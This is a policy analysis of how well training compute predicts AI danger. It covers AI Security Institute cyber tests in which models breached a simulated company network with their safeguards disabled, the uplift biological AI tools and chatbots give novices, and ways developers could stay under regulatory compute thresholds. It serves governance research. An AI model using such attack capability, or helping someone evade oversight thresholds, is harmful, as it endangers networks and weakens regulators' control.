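Actors can also use computing power to search for new methods. Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens using Claude to search for weaknesses in cryptography, according to *1st August 2026* (Willison, 2026). That is about a quarter of the estimated cost of factoring RSA-260. Unlike a factoring run, such a search has no predictable result. Willison also points out that OpenAI solved ten mathematical problems for less than $2,000 each but did not publish how many others it had tried without success.

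Some attacks on RSA avoid factoring. Researchers forged signatures for 1,024-bit keys without finding the primes, according to TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026). Their technique also lowers the estimated security of longer keys in some uses. The factoring formula covers only one way of defeating RSA, so an analyst who relies on it alone may overestimate a system's security.

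### What a network attack costs

In cyber operations, the model's capability matters far more than the number of chips the attacker has. The best evidence comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which builds simulated computer networks and lets AI models try to break into them. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers the hardest of these networks so far, a company network called Zero Energy.

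In the institute's earlier test networks, designers had arranged a sequence of vulnerabilities for an attacker to find. Designers had planted no way into Zero Energy, and security specialists had reviewed its design. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, compromised it in all 12 attempts without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts it completed, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

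The median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts was $168, according to the institute's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy...* (December 2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing.

The conditions favoured the models in several ways:

- The institute had switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse to help with attacks.
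- Nobody was defending the network.
- A mistake in the set-up gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended.

Success in 12 out of 12 attempts is good evidence that the model can do this reliably, but only on this network and under these conditions. If its true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. The test doesn't measure how often the model would succeed against a real company, whose security team might notice an intruder well within five hours.

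Low cost partly makes up for a low success rate. If real defences reduced the model's chance of success to 1 in 100, an attacker willing to break into any company would still spend an average of only $16,800 on computing per success. Breaking into a particular network would be harder, because early failures might alert its defenders. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now.

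At Lu's price per GPU-day, $168 would rent a chip for about two days, while the 2.9 million chip-days of a 10^26 FLOP training run would cost about $245 million. The attack therefore used roughly a millionth of the computing in a training run of that size. OpenAI has not published how much computing it used to train Astra, but even if the true figure is far from 10^26 FLOP, the attack would have used only a tiny fraction of it.

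### When a model becomes good enough

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures matter as much as Astra's successes, because cheap attempts are of little use if the model never succeeds. Sol never succeeded within the budget the institute allowed. It might have with many times more computing per attempt, since models often do better on cyber tasks when they can work for longer, but the test can't show whether it would have.

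Sol was not helpless at hacking, though. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compared it with GPT-6 Astra on other tasks, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy challenges | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
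| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

On most of these tests, Astra's success rate was two to four times Sol's. On Zero Energy, Astra succeeded every time, while Sol never did. An attack on a whole network takes many steps, so a small improvement at each step can produce a sudden jump in the success rate. An analyst who had watched only the Zero Energy results would have had no warning of the change, but the broader tests show that Sol already had part of the skill.

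It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from training compute. OpenAI may have used more compute, but it may also have improved its methods or training data. The institute's work on "time horizons", which measure the length of task a model can complete by how long the task takes human experts, gives a partial answer. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes the institute's February 2026 estimate that the horizon for 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is almost a sixfold increase in a year. The institute limited each model to 2.5 million tokens, so the newer models did not achieve this by using more tokens, though they may have used more computing per token.

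Progress then went faster than the estimate. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of the institute's earlier networks from start to finish, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Two companies reached a similar level within a short time, which suggests that the skill comes more from general progress in AI than from one developer's technique. The computing power of the leading developers is therefore a useful warning of what attackers may soon be able to do.

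An attacker's own computing power is much less informative. Someone who attacks through a commercial service uses the developer's chips, and the main obstacles are the developer's safeguards and its ability to close the account. Developers don't control access to open-weight models in this way, but those models are some months behind in cyber skills. An attacker's chips matter more when the goal is to attack many networks at once. At two chip-days per attempt, 1,000 chips could support about 500 attempts a day. A defender with the same model and chips could search its own networks for weaknesses first.

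## Does computing power show which biological AI models are dangerous?

The computing power of the leading AI developers is a weaker sign of danger in biology than in cyber operations, because university groups build many of the relevant models, often with computing power that a single laboratory can rent. From October 2023 to January 2025, the US government nevertheless tried to identify the dangerous ones by counting operations, with a special threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological data.

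### Advisers and design tools

The relevant AI models are general language models and specialised "biological tools". People can use language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, to learn biology and to plan and troubleshoot experiments. Biological tools predict how molecules behave or generate designs for new ones. Many are trained on DNA or protein sequences. Both molecules are chains of a few kinds of unit, so developers can write them as strings of letters and train a model on them much as they would on text.

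According to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, language models could lower the barriers for people who know little biology, while biological design tools could help skilled people make something more harmful than already exists. Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, writes that thousands of people can already make viruses without AI, so a model should be judged by how much it adds to that existing risk. He thinks most biological tools add little.

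The two kinds are also merging. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, describes agents that plan a task and run other software to complete it. A novice who could not operate a specialised tool may be able to ask an agent to do so. In *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a RAND Europe presentation, Zakaria (2026) warns that this fundamentally changes the risk. A compute threshold applies to one model at a time, so it misses a dangerous combination of two models that are each below it.

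### The line at 10^23

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained on "primarily biological sequence data". Developers had to describe their plans, their protection against theft and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to get dangerous outputs from a model. Both thresholds applied only until the Commerce Department set its own.

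The order does not explain why the biological threshold was a thousand times lower. Part of the reason is probably that specialised biological tools need about 100 times less training compute than general models, a figure Heim and Koessler take from earlier policy research. But a hundredfold reduction would have put the threshold at 10^24, above every publicly known biological model. The actual threshold of 10^23 covered one model, and more than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of it, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. Officials may therefore have added a safety margin to cover the next generation of models.

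Heim and Koessler named two conditions for a useful threshold in a specialised field: more compute should reliably bring more risk, and so few developers should exceed the threshold that officials can oversee them. They were unsure whether biology met either. Researchers have studied scaling laws much less for biological tools than for language models, and data quality matters more. The second condition is also doubtful. At 40% utilisation and $85 per chip-day, 10^23 operations cost about $250,000 on H100s, which many universities and small companies can afford.

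The threshold ended on 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked the whole order along with dozens of other Biden orders. The repeal was not a judgement on whether 10^23 was a good threshold for biology.

The European Commission uses the same number in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce language, or images or video from text. Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law for Now* points out that the second condition excludes biological models that meet the first.

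### Which models were above it?

ESM3, a protein model from the American company EvolutionaryScale, took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2024). It has 98 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion unique tokens. The usual formula (6 × parameters × tokens) gives only 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP from those figures, which implies that the model went through its data about 2.4 times on average. An outsider who knew the sizes of the model and dataset, but not the number of passes, would have underestimated the compute by more than half and still put ESM3 above the threshold.

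Evo 2 is a DNA model from the Arc Institute in California. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which works out to 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. According to NVIDIA, the developers used 2,048 H100s. At 40% utilisation, the training would take about a month on that many chips.

The protein-folding model AlphaFold 2 is well below the threshold. Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* reports that Evo 2 used about 150 times as much compute as AlphaFold. If this refers to AlphaFold 2, that model used roughly 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP. ESM-2, the predecessor of ESM3, is also below the threshold, since NVIDIA's *EvolutionaryScale Debuts With ESM3 Generative AI Model for Protein Design* reports that ESM3 used about 25 times as much compute as ESM-2.

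| Model | Works with | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Protein structures | About 1.5 × 10^22 | 0.15 |
| ESM-2 | Proteins | About 4.3 × 10^22 | 0.4 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Proteins | 6 × 10^23 | 6 |
| ESM3 | Proteins | 1.07 × 10^24 | 11 |
| Evo 2 | DNA | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 |

Of the three models above the threshold, the order could have covered only ESM3. Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap trained xTrimoPGLM-100B in 2023 on 768 A100s, but an American reporting rule would not have applied to them. The Arc Institute released Evo 2 in February 2025, a month after the order ended.

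The models below the line include well-known ones. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models, most of them released since September 2024, and finds that developers adapted about a fifth of them from an existing model. ESM-2 was by far the most common starting point, with 58 models built on it. A developer can adapt ESM-2 to a new purpose and stay below 10^23. Training compute would not show whether any of those 58 models was dangerous.

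### What the developer leaves out

Evo 2 used the most compute of the five, but it may not be the most dangerous. Its developers removed viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms from the training data. That should make it less useful for work on such viruses than its size suggests, and perhaps less useful than a much smaller model trained on them.

A model's training compute barely changes if its developer excludes viral proteins from the training data. Epoch AI reports that viruses account for only about 2% of the proteins in UniProtKB, a large public database. Removing them all would reduce training compute by about 2%, but could change what the model knows about viruses far more.

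However, leaving out data is not a permanent safeguard when anyone can download the model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a study in which researchers trained Evo 2 further on data about the missing viruses. The adapted model gained only a modest ability in the area that the developers had tried to exclude, so the exclusion still made misuse harder. But someone assessing the danger of a copy of Evo 2 would need to know what its user has added, and the compute figure for the original model does not show this.

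### How to stay under a threshold

The order's restriction to models trained on "primarily biological" data left a larger gap. Galactica, a language model trained mostly on scientific text and partly on biological data, used more than 10^23 operations. Halstead counts it as one of three known models above that figure, but Epoch AI thinks the order probably did not apply to it, because only a minority of its data was biological.

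A much larger model could have avoided reporting in the same way. Epoch AI estimates that public databases hold about 7 billion distinct protein sequences, and that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP typically learns from around ten trillion tokens. At ESM3's average of 277 tokens per protein, all of those sequences would make up 1.9 trillion tokens, or 19% of the model's training data. Training on them would take about 1.9 × 10^24 operations, nearly twice ESM3's total, but the developer would not have had to report the model unless its total training compute passed 10^26 operations.

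A developer could also do this on purpose by adding slightly more text than protein data when training a model like ESM3, so that biological data became the minority. This would double the computation and cost roughly $2.6 million more at the same rental price. That is a lot of money to avoid a report, but the text might also make the model easier to use. Officials could have closed the gap by counting only the operations used to train on biological data, whatever else the model learns from.

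Even then, the rule would have missed tools that don't work with sequences. Chan and colleagues describe a case in which researchers used a drug-discovery model to look for harmful molecules instead, and within hours it listed tens of thousands that were potentially toxic. Such a model works with small molecules rather than DNA or proteins, so the biological threshold would not have applied to it, however much compute it used. Tools for designing small molecules are one of the two largest categories in Epoch AI's database.

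### Rating tools by what they can do

RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found 1,131 biological AI tools and directly rated 57 of the most advanced, chosen to represent different tasks and designs. They scored each tool on its abilities relevant to misuse and on how mature and available it was. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 tools as "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 as "Amber", meaning they deserved a closer look. The remaining 29 needed no immediate action.

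A threshold of 10^23 would probably have missed most of the 13 Red tools, which RAND and its partner considered the most worrying. Halstead, writing after ESM3's release in 2024, knew of only three models above that threshold, and one of those was the mostly textual Galactica. The Red tools therefore cannot all be high-compute models unless the number of such models grew quickly. Zakaria says that developers can build many biological tools with modest compute and open data, and that hardware controls often don't cover these tools.

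The 57 rated tools were a selection of the most advanced, so the ratings do not show that a quarter of all biological tools are dangerous. The scores are also expert judgements, and Zakaria recommends testing the priority tools in more depth. Halstead explains that this is difficult because fully testing a design tool might require someone to create a new hazard and find out whether it works, whereas an expert can test a chatbot by checking whether it gives away something experts already know. He therefore prefers that governments begin by reviewing published research.

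More than 60% of the Red tools were fully open source. Chan and colleagues report that the study found no correlation between a tool's abilities relevant to misuse and how openly its developers shared it, which suggests that developers were not holding back the riskier tools. Two tools with the same compute and abilities can still pose different risks if anyone can copy one but the other's developer can refuse suspicious users.

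Compute is a poor guide to which biological models are dangerous, though it works fairly well for language models. One reason is that most language models share a similar design and task, which makes their compute figures comparable, while biological tools do dozens of different jobs. Among the few biological tools for which it had estimates, Epoch AI found training runs from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI also concludes that data limits progress more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for abilities related to misuse. Making a model larger cannot teach it the complex traits that make a disease dangerous, because nobody has enough good measurements of them to train it on.

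### What novices managed with a chatbot

Assessing general language models requires a different kind of evidence, because the worry is what they let a person do. Early studies were mostly reassuring. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed a RAND test with 45 participants and an OpenAI test with 100. Neither found that people with a language model did significantly better at planning or answering questions than people with only the internet. Several of the people who wrote the review worked for AI companies, but the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises the US Congress, had reached a similar conclusion in January 2024.

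*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of hands-on laboratory work, which none of those participants had to do. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Participants worked without a teacher on five tasks that represented skills used in virology, with 39 four-hour sessions available over eight weeks.

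Of the 77 people with language models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to show whether language models helped. The 95% range for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so language models might have cut the chance of success by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the main comparison. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most.

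The effect was much larger for work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of tasks. The novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

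Knowledge is therefore becoming less of an obstacle, but practical skill was still a large one in the summer of 2025. The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and novices might learn more from newer ones. Chan and colleagues also describe AI systems that control laboratory robots, which could replace some of the manual skill the novices lacked. Hong and colleagues let participants choose among several frontier models, so their trial can't show whether a model trained with a tenth of the compute would have helped less.

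### From compute to capability thresholds

AI companies now mostly decide on safeguards by testing what a model can do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which 9 of 12 companies' safety policies contained capability thresholds. If tests suggest a model could substantially help someone build a biological weapon, for instance, the company has to protect it better before release. Such tests measure dangerous abilities more directly than a count of computing operations does. But companies can run them only once they have a model to test, and they often use private tests that outsiders can't check.

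Anterola and colleagues tried to turn the companies' different definitions into one common minimum, based on expected harm:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

A model's contribution is the difference between this figure with AI and without it. They then adjust for how the company releases the model, usually counting open weights for more than a service that can refuse customers. They produced a usable but uncertain number for cyberattacks, and concluded that the evidence for biology was too limited. Even for one typical task, the top of the laboratory trial's estimated range is 3.5 times the bottom. The other two terms are harder still to estimate, because attempts are rare and the harm could be anything from nothing to a pandemic.

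Simple tests can also mislead. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gave 32 language models requests related to harmful proteins and used other software to judge whether the answers were biologically plausible. Models' refusal rates had almost no correlation with their overall risk scores. The score depended mostly on whether a model could write a plausible protein, although the few models that refused nearly everything were safe by this measure. In two families of open-weight models, the larger version scored about twice as high as the smaller one, which is consistent with risk rising with compute. But a model with 20 billion parameters scored higher than another developer's model with 70 billion. The scores are computer predictions that nobody checked by making the proteins.

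Capability thresholds have so far done little about specialised tools, because universities build most of these tools and have not adopted such thresholds. In Epoch AI's database, 95% of frontier language models had some documented safeguard, compared with 1.4% of the other models. Testing is therefore weakest among the developers that a compute threshold is most likely to miss.

RAND's observatory is meant to fill part of this gap by rating new tools as they appear, warning governments about the most worrying ones and letting developers assess their own. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), a RAND report from August 2026 goes further, with nine measures that include protecting some biological tools and datasets and disrupting access to the materials that a weapon requires. Halstead similarly favours making companies that sell synthetic DNA check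 every order. Such checks work whether or not the customer used AI to produce the design, although he expects that screening will have to improve as design tools do.

### Compute in biotechnology strategy

Governments also want to lead in biotechnology for its medicines, crops and materials, and compute is only one of several inputs here too. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology emphasises data. Hujber, writing for the innovation-policy group SSTI, highlights the commission's proposal that Congress authorise the Energy Department to create a "Web of Biological Data", which would combine information now spread over many collections. The department already runs national laboratories and some of the world's fastest supercomputers, so it has the scientists and machines needed to use the data.

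President Trump's Genesis Mission, launched by a White House order in November 2025, follows a similar plan for science in general. The order directs the Energy Department to combine its resources in one secure platform. Mondaq's *A National AI Platform Takes Shape* says the aim is to join federal supercomputers, data and specialised laboratories, and notes that the order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project. Hujber thinks these ideas came partly from the commission's report.

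Growth rates support the emphasis on data and laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for the largest protein language models has recently grown 3.7-fold a year, doubling about every six months. The Protein Data Bank, which holds experimentally measured protein structures, grew by 6.5% between 2022 and 2023. At that rate it would double in 11 years. It is the most used dataset in Epoch AI's survey of biological models. DNA databases grow faster, at about 31% a year, but a sequence alone doesn't show what a molecule does. AI can predict hundreds of millions of structures, but someone still has to check them in a laboratory.

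A chip shortage would also hold back a rival's biotechnology less than its frontier language models. Training Evo 2 would cost about $5.5 million at 40% utilisation and $85 per chip-day. It was trained on 2,048 chips, about a thousandth of China's estimated stock of 1.9 million H100-equivalents, and Chinese developers trained a leading protein model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, as early as 2023. Compute might matter more if new laboratories produced data much faster, or if companies began running AI agents on thousands of research projects at once.

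The commission's plan to make biological data easier to use partly conflicts with RAND's advice to protect it. But viruses make up such a small part of the protein data that a government could restrict the most sensitive records and still open nearly all the rest to researchers.

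## When does computing power mislead about what an AI system can do?

Compute is a better guide to what general language models can do than to what biological tools can do, and governments have relied on this in their rules. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10^25. These thresholds are a practical test of compute as a measure, because they work only if the models above them are the ones that most need attention.

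### What the laws count

The EU's law presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". According to Heim and Koessler, the developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against attack. These duties have applied since August 2025, but enforcement began only a year later, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline. Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) that the Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

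California makes developers above its threshold publish information about new models and report serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The US order, since revoked, had no revenue test.

The laws also depart from Heim and Koessler's advice to count only the main training run. The EU's law suggests also counting fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, and California's law also counts fine-tuning and training by trial and error. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for the main run and 3 × 10^24 to teach the model to reason. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, which is below the EU's threshold, but the EU's method gives a total of 1.1 × 10^25, which is above it.

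### A first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter for identifying models that officials should examine more closely. Officials can apply the filter early because developers can estimate the number of operations before training starts. A cloud company can confirm the figure without seeing the model. Small developers are automatically exempt because training above the threshold is expensive. Thresholds are also hard to evade, since using less compute with the same methods normally produces a weaker model.

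Supporters of compute thresholds admit that compute is a crude measure of capability and an even cruder one of risk. They would therefore use it to trigger a notification and tests, but generally not to decide which safeguards a model finally needs. Capability tests are more accurate, but both they and user counts come too late to serve as a first filter.

The best-known critic of compute thresholds is Hooker, who led the research arm of Cohere, a language model developer, when she wrote *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and doubts that anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. She also points out that no model in use at the time met the US order's threshold of 10^26 operations, so the order addressed imagined future risks more than existing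 ones. That objection became weaker within a year, as developers began to pass the threshold.

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper based on her essay, notes that removing duplicates from the training data can improve a model without more compute. It also lists small models that beat much larger ones. For example, Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat the older Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

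This comparison exaggerates the difference in compute. Falcon trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens, which implies 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta trained the small Llama on far more text, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Llama had 22 times fewer parameters but used only about five times less compute. A fivefold reduction in well under a year is still a serious problem for a fixed threshold.

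Cohere contrasts compute with measures such as low birth weight, which has a clear, well-documented link to harm. But Heim and Koessler want officials to use compute much as doctors use low birth weight, as a reason to examine the case before deciding what to do. They also argue that Hooker misdescribes the laws, which mostly require reports and tests.

The remaining disagreement is about the consequences of misclassifying a model. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer has to do some paperwork and testing, but officials may never look at a dangerous model that falls below it. Cohere worries that thresholds will draw attention away from smaller models already in use and encourage developers to design models that stay under the limit. Heim and Koessler answer that other rules should cover the smaller models, which is reasonable in principle but works only where such rules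 exist.

### How many models pass the threshold?

A filter is useful only if it leaves few enough models for officials to examine. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many will pass each threshold. They assume that the world's use of AI compute grows about 4.1-fold a year and that 40% of it, later 30%, goes into training released models. They then divide this training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of it. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions, which gave these medians and 90% ranges:

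| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The forecast has been fairly accurate so far. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 entries, almost exactly halfway between the forecast's medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens more models would pass the EU's threshold within months. Epoch AI's separate projection of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 is also within the forecast's range.

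Kumar and Manning's check of their forecasting method is weaker than it looks, because they tested it on 2020 to 2023 after using data from those same years to build it. Every true count fell within the predicted range.

The current count of models above the threshold is uncertain. Epoch AI rates its compute estimates as high-precision for only 9 of the 33 models and as speculative for 10. Another 22 models might belong on the list. Officials can demand figures from developers, but an outside analyst often can't tell which side of the threshold a model is on.

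Some models on the list are not on sale in Europe, so the EU's law does not cover them. The workload is still large for the Commission's evaluation unit, which has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 32 more models will exceed the threshold in 2026 and another 48 in 2028.

Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to spare their own companies. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so. It could also define the threshold relative to the largest model so far. Kumar and Manning expect a steady 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest, although the 90% range is 6 to 35.

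### When methods improve

Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. It rises as researchers find better network designs, cleaner data and training methods that waste fewer operations. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then after t years a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP takes:

10^26 / 3^t

The computing power needed for training falls to 10^25 operations after 2.1 years and 10^24 after 4.2. At the rental price used earlier, the training cost falls from about $245 million to $25 million and then to $2.5 million. A model that would have exceeded California's threshold at the start is only just at the EU's after two years, and is well below both after four.

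Threefold a year is only an average, and differences between developers can be much larger. Meta's largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. DeepSeek's V3, released about five months later, took roughly 3.3 × 10^24. SemiAnalysis gives the Llama model 86 and V3 94.1 on a combined score from four benchmarks. V3 therefore did better with about a twelfth of the compute, while five months of progress at that rate would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 1.6.

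Most of the difference must have come from choices the two companies made. Meta's model uses all of its parameters for every token, while V3 uses about one in eighteen. DeepSeek also trained V3 partly on the output of a stronger reasoning model. An analyst who assumed the two companies were equally efficient would have ranked their models in the wrong order.

Better methods help the leaders as well as the followers. The largest training runs grow about 4.2-fold a year, so in 2.1 years the leaders use some 20 times as much compute, and better methods make each operation achieve ten times as much. By the time a follower can use 10^25 FLOP to reach a capability that once took 10^26, the best models have the equivalent of 200 times the original compute. Better methods make a fixed amount of compute a poor guide to a fixed capability, but they don't by themselves remove the advantage of having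 more chips.

Legislators would have to divide a threshold by three each year to keep it at the same capability, but multiply it by about four each year to keep the number of regulated models roughly constant. After two years, a threshold of 10^26 would fall to 1.1 × 10^25 under the first policy and rise to 1.8 × 10^27 under the second. Heim and Koessler see reasons to move in either direction. The right choice depends on whether a capability stays dangerous once it is common or society adapts to it.

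Officials could instead count "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for improvements in methods. If methods become three times as efficient each year, 10^25 FLOP in 2026 would count as 9 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024 terms. Heim and Koessler consider this a better measure of risk but much harder to calculate, because developers keep their best methods secret and an improvement may help with mathematics but not with hacking. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Li, Cuéllar and Chayes, 2025) advises governments to plan for replacing the measure itself as well as updating the threshold.

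### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation can save much more compute than a year of improvements in training methods. A developer gives a strong model (the "teacher") many questions and trains a weaker one (the "student") on the answers. The teacher's worked solutions contain the steps that succeed, so the student doesn't have to discover them by trial and error.

DeepSeek compared the two approaches in its 2025 report on the R1 model. Its researchers gave one copy of an open-weight Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters long training by trial and error, after which it solved 47% of the problems on a hard mathematics exam. They trained another copy on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, and it solved 72.6%.

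The second method needed very little compute. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the student saw each one twice, training took 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. Alibaba had used about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train the original model, so distillation increased the student's total training compute by less than a thousandth.

The EU's broader definition would add the operations the teacher used to write the examples, but these are also few. The definition does not mention the operations used to train the teacher, although the student's new skill depends on them.

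Distillation is limited because someone has to train a strong teacher model first, and because the student improves mainly at the kinds of task in the examples. A company that sells access to its model can also limit distillation by finding customers who collect answers in bulk and closing their accounts. This is harder when customers spread their questions over many accounts, and impossible when the teacher is an open-weight model.

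### Spending more when the model runs

Training thresholds leave out the compute that people use to run a finished model. A user can let a model reason for longer or make it try a problem many times. If it succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts and a 90% chance in 45. The user must be able to recognise a correct answer, so repetition helps most with tasks that a computer can check. A program can automatically test whether attack code works, but not whether a plan for a military campaign is good.

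When software makers publish a security fix before users have received it, an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026, GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. That sum would rent an H100 for about 12 days, enough for about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, far too little to train such a model.

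Run-time compute also makes it harder to infer training compute from test scores. Epoch AI could not estimate training compute this way for OpenAI's o1 and o3, because these models get part of their performance from long reasoning at run time. Epoch put both models on its list because OpenAI had the necessary chips and probably built o1 and o3 on a very large model.

Governments could also count run-time compute, but it is difficult to regulate. A threshold per answer would miss an attacker who asks for thousands of short answers, and a threshold per customer would catch ordinary businesses. For open-weight models, no company can see the total run-time compute used.

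### Training across several sites

Spreading a training run over many sites can mislead anyone who judges a developer by its largest cluster. It doesn't take a model below a legal threshold, because it doesn't reduce the number of operations.

Training a model across sites is difficult because the sites have to share their updates to it. Suppose two sites train copies of a model with 100 billion parameters and exchange two bytes for each parameter. That is 200 gigabytes, which takes 16 seconds to send over a connection of 100 gigabits per second. If a training step takes 10 seconds, exchanging after every step more than doubles the training time. Exchanging after every 100 steps adds less than 2%, but the copies diverge between exchanges, which can make the combined model slightly worse.

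Google DeepMind researchers tested this idea in 2023 with a method called DiLoCo. It matched ordinary training on small models while exchanging 500 times less data. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of it to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using machines on three continents. The training took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold.

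Large companies can build fast private connections between their own sites. Google said it trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra across several data centres, and Epoch AI estimates that the training used 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Training across sites at this scale was therefore possible by 2023, at least for a company with Google's networks and engineers.

Biden's order also required companies to report large clusters, but it counted each data centre separately. The threshold was a peak of at least 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. A company with 60,000 H100s at each of two sites would have had nothing to report under that clause. At 40% utilisation, the two sites together could perform 10^26 FLOP in 24 days, although the completed model would still have been reportable.

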